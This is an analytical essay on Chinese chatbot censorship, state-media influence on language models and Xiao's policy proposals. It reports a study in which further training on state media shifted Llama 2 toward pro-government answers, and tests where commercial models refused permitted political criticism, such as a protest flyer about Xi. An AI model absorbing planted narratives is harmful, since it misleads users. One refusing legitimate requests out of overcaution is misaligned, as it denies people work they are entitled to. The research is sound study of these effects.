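When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input, it did so in all five tests. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese, along with a question about "May 35th", a code for 4 June, the date of the massacre. Baidu-Chat blocked only one test at input, but it often stopped a conversation just after preparing a web search, with much the same effect.

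Output blocking was far less regular. Counting each version at each service separately, the researchers found 349 cases in which a filter blocked at least one of the five answers to a question. The filter blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. The model words its answer differently each time, so only some answers include whatever the filter reacts to. The filters can also be crude. When asked who leads China, Qwen gave a plain, correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the service replaced it with a content warning.

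Searching the web seems to have made some services less likely to answer. DeepSeek answered 88% of the questions for which it skipped the search, excluding those it blocked at input, but only 22% of those for which it completed one. The search may not be the cause, because DeepSeek chose when to search and may have done so for more sensitive questions. Some of its searches found Xiao's own China Digital Times, which the Great Firewall blocks in mainland China. The site turned up in 11 searches, and DeepSeek blocked the answer in seven of them.

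The trained refusals are inconsistent, which shows why companies need filters. Ablove and colleagues treat these refusals as a side issue and describe their findings as anecdotal. They counted 57 stock refusals, 36 from DeepSeek, but no question drew one every time. Questions that drew any refusals drew an average of three in five tests. Qwen's answers were just as inconsistent when it was asked in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his job as foreign minister. One answer called his removal a "normal cadre rotation". The other four gave the official reason, "lifestyle issues", and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

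A company that is legally responsible for every answer can't rely on a model that declines three times in five. Cleaning the training data won't solve the problem either, because there is too much to check and a model can produce forbidden claims that weren't in the data. The measures require the company to stop illegal content while the model is generating it. An outside filter on the model's output does this, although the measures don't explicitly require one.

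The services have changed a great deal since the study, and companies have replaced the versions it tested, which included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-1.0 and Qwen-2.5-Max. The main tests ran from the United States, with smaller checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so users in mainland China may have encountered different filters. The tests do show that these services applied Chinese censorship to users abroad.

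### Generative censorship

Two terms from a National Endowment for Democracy panel, *China Salon on Emergent Digital Repression* (July 2025), describe what a model can do beyond refusing to answer. In generative censorship, an AI system produces the state's preferred account as well as withholding others. Semantic sovereignty is state control over what words mean as well as what information circulates.

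Only "semantic sovereignty" is clearly Xiao's term. The National Endowment for Democracy's summary attributes it to him but uses "generative censorship" without attributing it to anyone. The other speaker, David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technology and national security, said that China had done "a remarkable job nailing Jello to the wall". The summary opens with the claim that AI can censor a million posts in under a second, but it doesn't attribute the claim to either speaker or give a source.

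Qwen's "normal cadre rotation" is a small example of generative censorship. It is harder to spot than a block, because a user who sees a warning knows that something is missing. The effect also reaches beyond Chinese politics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found that some Chinese models, when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries, often stopped discussing the country in question and turned to obvious propaganda, reciting China's official positions.

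Developers abroad can download many Chinese models and run them on their own computers, which removes the company's external filters but not these trained behaviors. Wang describes a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

### Chinese state media in American models

The endowment's summary also claims that AI-generated content from China is spreading across the internet and influencing models made elsewhere. The best test of a closely related claim is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in Nature in July 2026. It traces news that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates, most of which has nothing to do with AI, from training data to the answers of commercial models.

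The researchers began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training LLMs. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models had evidently been trained on such material too. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web.

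To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that they chose this model because its original training data included little or no Chinese state media. After training on only 6,400 documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original when both answered in Chinese. If the extra training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%.

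They also asked both versions in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model's answer was yes. After retraining on 64,000 documents, the answer was that China's socialist system is a form of democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy". This is close to what Xiao means by semantic sovereignty, because the model still uses the word "democracy" but with the Party's meaning. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers urge caution about the experiment because the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most.

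Nobody outside the companies could repeat the experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Nine human raters who did not know the purpose of the comparison agreed in 75.3% of the cases they judged. In a wider test across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free. The team has since repeated its analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, with similar results.

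The evidence is weakest on whether state-scripted text influences the commercial models' answers. Chinese writers who censor themselves, and others who sincerely support the government, also fill the web with favourable text, and comparing answers in two languages can't separate their influence from that of state media. The comparison also can't show which answer is fairer. But the Llama experiment shows that state text can produce a gap between the answers in the two languages, and the completed phrases show that commercial models have absorbed some of that text. Together, these findings are good evidence that state media accounts for part of the gap.

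The study doesn't show a Chinese operation against American models. State media wrote for Chinese readers, and AI companies later collected the text. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have tried to shape what LLMs write, though they expect such attempts in future. The summary's narrower claim, that AI-generated Chinese content is already having this effect, remains untested.

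American models can also defer to censorship, apparently more from excessive caution than from absorbed propaganda. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. On average, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% involving five freer ones. Some models mentioned the foreign country's laws when they refused. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so companies can avoid the problem.

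### Machine speed and its limits

Xiao's phrase "state control at machine speed" describes the input filters well, since they act immediately and give the same result every time. It fits the output filters less well, since in most cases they let through at least one of five answers to a question. When Xiao saw the leaked dataset, he expected LLMs to allow granular control, but the study he co-wrote describes a "persistent reliance on traditional, dated blocking strategies". The filters are fast but can miss fine distinctions, as when one removes Xi's name from a correct answer about who leads China.

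In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, gives a reason to expect such limits to last. He draws on what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". A censorship system learns from examples of dissent, but repression makes people avoid sensitive subjects or write in code, which leaves fewer clear examples. Censors could add posts from X or Facebook, but critics there write differently from people on Weibo. They could also pay foreign workers to write examples, but few foreigners know the slang. During the Covid protests, people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect. Because of these gaps, censors still need people.

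Law wants to encourage dissidents, and he probably overstates the point when he writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". An LLM is trained on a wide range of text and may recognise a new allusion without having seen that exact phrase. Under the prompt in the leaked dataset, the model only has to identify what an article is about, which is much easier than decoding a pun. But the services' treatment of "May 35th" fits his account fairly well, since that code is old and famous enough for any censor to know it. A new joke would be a harder test, and the 2026 study did not measure how quickly filters start catching new ones.

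Law also says it is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That figure covers public security in general and predates today's chatbots, so it gives a sense of how much money LLMs could save but is not evidence that they have saved any.

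Companies may be getting better at trained refusal. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, quoted by Global Voices, asked DeepSeek's R1 model about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The version from early 2025 gave a detailed answer with a slight official slant. The answer from an update a few months later was less detailed and more firmly in favour of China's position. This was only one question to one company's model, but it suggests a move towards control that users can't see. If companies make such training reliable, they will need fewer of the blocks that Xiao and his colleagues counted, and the censorship will be much harder for outsiders to measure.

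## Whether AI favours autocracies, and what Xiao asks democracies to do

Xiao's claim that AI's need for centralised data favours autocracies takes up a single sentence of his 2024 testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP. He cited no study, and the sentence skips several steps. Written out in full, the argument needs four claims:

- AI depends on masses of data held centrally. Xiao states this.
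- Autocracies can gather and pool data with fewer limits. He leaves this out of the sentence, though in 2019 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China's large datasets were making its algorithms more precise, comprehensive and fast.
- The data are accurate enough for what rulers want to know. He assumes this.
- Rulers therefore gain more from AI than democracies do. This is his conclusion, but it is a comparison, so evidence from China alone can't establish it.

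### Data, chips and faces

AI needs more than data. A later report by the House Select Committee on the CCP attributes China's "lagging model capabilities" to weak chips, and those to shortcomings in its chip-making equipment. The data also doesn't have to belong to a state, since American companies collected the text behind ChatGPT and Claude without any government pooling it for them. Xiao said in the Senate that the United States led in many areas of AI, but not in applying face and voice recognition. A state with identity photographs and street cameras has an obvious advantage in both.

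It is easier to show that autocracies face fewer limits. According to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025), China stands out for the types and volumes of data it seeks from public and private sources. The limits that remain are mostly practical, such as police databases that don't work together.

The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that such data is very valuable to companies. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), they compared Chinese facial-recognition firms that had police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras to firms whose contracts gave them less footage. The firms with more footage went on to produce more software, including software for commercial customers.

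In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao asked whether the technology helps the government politically. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases worked, they used the weather, since people protest more on pleasant days. Such days brought less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

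This study is the best quantitative support for Xiao's argument, and it fits the aftermath of the November 2022 protests, when police identified people quickly and warned them off. But its unrest data come from news reports, so a local government that became better at suppressing news would also look calmer. The study covers facial recognition, and its period ends before chatbots. Because it compares Chinese localities only with each other, it shows that an autocracy can gain from AI, but not that an autocracy gains more than a democracy does.

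### What fear does to the data

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued the opposite in their 2022 Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion*. Leaders in democracies can learn that a policy is failing from elections, the press and open argument. Autocracies have weaker versions of these, and their officials have reasons to report good news. They think that machine learning trained on such information will repeat its errors to the leadership and make them seem objective. They worry more about a dictator trusting these results than about one who sees everything.

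Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts made a related argument in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). Nathan Law borrowed a phrase from the paper to describe the shortage of clear examples of dissent. More data of the same kind won't fix that shortage, because the dissenting opinions are missing from all of it.

Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different data. Fear changes what people write, what they tell pollsters and what a county official reports to the province, but it doesn't change their faces. A camera that matches protesters to identity cards works just as well when people are afraid, and perhaps better, since nobody can object to it. AI is therefore likely to help an autocrat more with finding a known person than with learning what the public wants. The case of the Zhengzhou cyclists fits this well, since officials had plenty of footage and still misjudged the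 fad.

Xiao's claim is sound if he means that AI strengthens the Chinese police. The broader claim about political systems in general is unproven, and the arguments about bad data are a fairly good reason to doubt it.

### The other AI in Xiao's testimony

Later in the same hearing, Xiao asked for money to build "decentralized generative AI tools", which he called another threat to the Party's control of ideology and online content. On patriotism, for example, he said ChatGPT will distinguish love of country from love of government, while a model trained on Party material treats the country, the Party, the culture and the people as the same thing. He thought Chinese users would prefer an uncensored alternative if they had one.

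This seems to conflict with "The Emperor Got AI", because a decentralised version of AI wouldn't be much of a threat if AI by its nature favoured central power. The two statements are compatible if the first is about training a model, which takes a great deal of data and many chips, and the second is about using one. Once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it onto their own computer. The political effect therefore depends heavily on what developers release, which isn't covered in Xiao's sentence about data.

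Xiao divided the field into big American companies and Chinese companies that must censor. That division is less clear now that Chinese companies have released many capable downloadable models. A student in Chengdu who runs one offline avoids the developer's filters and sends it no record of the questions. The model still has the censorship it learned in training, but people with the right skills can change that too. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

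The student would still need a decent computer and a way to obtain the retrained version, since the Great Firewall blocks Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. An offline model also has no information about events after its training, such as a protest the day before. Open models therefore modestly support Xiao's hope, but they don't replace circumvention tools.

### The People's Republic without the Great Firewall

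The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked Xiao what would happen if the Great Firewall disappeared. Xiao replied that the People's Republic "will no longer exist given enough time". He compared the firewall to the Berlin Wall, and argued that the government can't answer basic questions about who elected it and whom it represents, so its legitimacy would collapse if people could debate them openly. By the firewall he mainly meant the barrier to foreign content. He said that all of China's domestic censorship relies on this barrier, because without it deleted material could reach the public again from abroad.

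The phrase "given enough time" makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, but there are reasons to doubt it. The Party blocked Google and Facebook about 15 years before the hearing, and it had held power without those blocks until then. Vietnam's Communist Party still rules a country where Facebook is hugely popular, although it makes the company remove posts. But China's leaders spend heavily on the firewall and punish people who get round it, so they evidently think it matters.

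Nat Kretchun of the Open Technology Fund, who appeared alongside Xiao, disagreed with him about what keeps users on China's domestic internet. In his written statement, Kretchun (2024) argued that China has replaced the global internet, not just blocked it. Most of the world's Chinese speakers already use WeChat and other domestic platforms, and a generation has grown up without the outside internet and doesn't miss it. Search engines leave out censored sites, and censors block discussion of how to get around the controls. He wrote that policymakers are "well beyond" the idea of "unblock it and they will come".

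Xiao answered that this parallel world "doesn't really hold water" once the firewall is down. He also pointed to the tens of millions of people who already use circumvention tools. They are a small share of China's more than a billion internet users, and some use the tools for games or work email rather than politics.

Both men could cite an experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019 as *The Impact of Media Censorship*. Chen and Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months from late 2015. They gave a randomly chosen group a free tool for bypassing internet censorship. They also temporarily encouraged some of that group to read foreign news, partly through quizzes about it with cash rewards for correct answers.

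Free access alone did very little, which is Kretchun's point. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. But students who had also been encouraged to read those sites kept reading them after the rewards stopped, and were more willing to pay for access themselves. They knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. These changes lasted, as Xiao would expect.

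The students also passed on a little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang put the low demand and limited spread into a simple model, and concluded that the censorship system could survive even if many citizens had uncensored access.

The experiment is an imperfect test of Xiao's forecast because the firewall still stood, and the students' friends and the people they followed were mostly behind it. If it fell for everyone, foreign platforms could compete for Chinese users, and news might spread much faster than it did between roommates. The subjects were also students in the capital, who may differ from factory workers or pensioners. Still, the results suggest that many people would keep using WeChat right after the firewall fell, which makes a quick collapse look unlikely.

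Better information would not necessarily produce the views Xiao hopes for, either. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2019) told a House committee that five surveys had found Chinese attitudes to foreign policy generally hawkish, and more so among younger people. She also found plenty of discontent with Xi Jinping. Xiao himself warned the committee in 2024 not to underestimate nationalism.

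### Venezuela, Myanmar and the export of surveillance

Xiao told the House committee that China was giving the world "a blueprint for establishing a digital totalitarian state". He offered two examples.

His account of Venezuela is well supported. In November 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC), a state-owned company, for helping Nicolás Maduro's government restrict the internet and spy on opponents. The Treasury said CEIEC had provided training, expertise and software since 2017, and that the software included a commercial version of the Great Firewall. Venezuela's state internet provider, which the Treasury said controlled 70% of the country's service, often blocked independent newspapers. These accusations come from a government hostile to Maduro, but they are specific and match what Xiao said.

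Xiao said that Myanmar's military junta had just deployed a system that could intercept web traffic and block VPNs, and that it came from "the same company". He was right about the technology, but the supplier was probably Geedge Networks. Documents leaked from Geedge in 2025, more than 100,000 in all, show its equipment in the data centres of Myanmar's internet providers. Fang Binxing, the computer scientist known as the father of the Great Firewall, links the two cases. Xiao called him the chief scientist of the company in both cases, and Fang is an investor in Geedge.

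At the event where Xiao spoke of machine speed, NED said over 80 countries had Chinese surveillance and censorship technology. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute gave the House committee the same figure. That figure covers very different cases, and Cooper's examples ranged from Venezuela and Cuba to "safe city" cameras in Marseille, where French courts and a free press can restrain the people who watch the footage.

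Weiss accepted that China's investment had made it cheaper for other governments to watch their citizens, but she saw no deliberate effort to make those governments more like China's. She thought Beijing wanted to protect the Party's own rule, and that how buyers used the equipment depended on local politics. Ecuador installed cameras with Chinese help, and residents complained that there were too few staff to watch them or respond to crimes. After a new administration took office in 2017, it began investigating abuses of the system and let the New York Times review its records.

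In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI bought from the United States. The purchases from China also coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions. The purchases during unrest suggest that frightened governments seek out the technology, as Weiss would expect. But Chinese sales can still strengthen autocracy when nobody in Beijing plans it, which is enough to support much of Xiao's warning. The word "blueprint" goes too far if he means that buyers end up with China's political system, since they don't get the Party, its informers or WeChat along with the cameras.

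### Cutting off companies, money and expertise

In 2019 Xiao urged the Senate to disrupt the supply chains of Chinese surveillance companies. His written answers were more careful than his speech. He named Intel, Nvidia, Seagate and Western Digital as suppliers of essential components to firms such as Hikvision and Dahua, but advised against listing every company that helps with repression, since any Chinese technology company can be forced to censor or hand over data. He preferred a narrow test, such as whether a company sells surveillance equipment directly to the authorities in Xinjiang. Even a narrow test could implicate the wrong company. For example, the facial-recognition company Megvii reportedly had no part in a Xinjiang police app that contained its code.

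This proposal assumes that Chinese firms can't easily replace foreign parts. Four months after the hearing, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, including Hikvision, Dahua and Megvii. Washington added broad controls on advanced chips in 2022. Geedge's trouble developing its predictive software under US restrictions suggests the controls can slow this work. But the House committee's report on chips found gaps in policy and enforcement. The controls also reduce American suppliers' sales and give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own parts.

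Some lawmakers think a narrow list cannot work. One told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that links between China's companies and its military undermine sanctions on individual firms, and called for country-wide bans on key technologies. Such bans would be simpler to enforce, but they would also affect companies with no role in surveillance, which Xiao wanted to avoid.

Xiao made six recommendations in his written statement of 2024. Those he discussed at the hearing included limits on American investment in companies central to censorship and surveillance. When a congressman suggested ending all investment in China, Xiao said he wasn't qualified to recommend that. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese AI meant for mass surveillance, and in December 2025 Congress wrote limits on investment into law. Xiao had argued in 2019 that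 Congress should act because a president might trade controls away for something else.

MeriTalk reported that he also wanted sanctions on individuals such as Fang and a blacklist of universities and research institutes that work on these technologies. Both proposals rest on the assumption that expertise is scarce. Sanctions on a few people would do little harm to the United States, but they may not affect a scientist who works in Beijing and keeps no money abroad. A blacklist is riskier, because the same research can improve a police camera or a medical scanner. Xiao had noted in 2019 that experts disagreed about how dangerous such research partnerships were.

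The nearest thing to Xiao's blacklist is a Pentagon list of foreign institutions. The Pentagon updated it on 23 July 2026, according to MLex's *China vows support for research institutions targeted by US sanctions* (2026). It names 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, including Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports that the Pentagon cited unauthorised technology transfers as the reason for the list. Censorship was not the stated reason, so the list only partly matches Xiao's proposal. China's commerce ministry promised to support the institutions.

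### Reaching users, buyers and engineers

Xiao's oldest request is for more money for circumvention. It follows from his belief that the regime depends on the firewall, but there is a case for the money even if he is wrong about that. In 2019 he said that better funding would not completely undermine the firewall but could still give millions of people a freer flow of information. That is much easier to defend than the claim that the People's Republic would end without the firewall. Kretchun wrote that millions of people in China regularly use VPNs his fund supports, and that about half of the digital audience there for Radio Free Asia and Voice of America comes through these tools.

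Xiao told the committee that getting the tools to people is harder than building them. Apple admitted removing 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 at Beijing's request, according to Senate testimony by Fish (2024). Xiao said that the state also runs its own VPNs, which record what people do and let them search X but not reach Voice of America. China Digital Times has translated a post about universities that use software to identify and punish students who get round the firewall.

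Chen and Yang's results suggest spending part of the money on giving people reasons to use circumvention tools. Kretchun proposed finding groups with a particular need, such as the tens of millions of internal migrants who lack full rights where they live, and giving them news they already look for. Xiao suggested programmes for Chinese students abroad, and Kretchun said that people who have lived overseas are among the most skilled users of these tools when they return.

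The US government has since made this work less secure. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media cancelled the Open Technology Fund's grant and reversed the decision only after the fund sued. Radio Free Asia stopped producing news that October for lack of money. In 2024 Cooper had asked for a "moonshot" and estimated that American spending on internet freedom was far below 1% of what China spends on control.

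For countries that buy Chinese systems, Xiao recommended public education about the risks, aimed at their opposition parties, media and civil society. This assumes that buyers have a choice and that voters can influence it. That assumption is close to Weiss's view and fits Ecuador better than Venezuela. Public education costs little, but it doesn't replace the cameras a city would buy from China. Cooper thought the United States and its allies might have to subsidise alternatives in important countries. Xiao also wanted the United States to set an example, because American companies sell surveillance technology to "dubious regimes" and American authorities use it in dubious ways at home. To follow that advice, the companies would have to give up sales and the authorities some police powers.

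Xiao's appeal to engineers doesn't depend on any government acting. At the NED event in July 2025 he told the people who build the Party's censorship systems, "Your names will be in history for the expertise you contribute," and asked whether they wanted to carry that moral burden. The appeal assumes that the system still needs skilled people who could refuse. Xiao risks nothing by making it, but an engineer in Beijing who acted on it could lose their career, and one who leaked documents could go to prison. Somebody did leak Geedge's files, though nobody has shown that an appeal like Xiao's prompted the leak.
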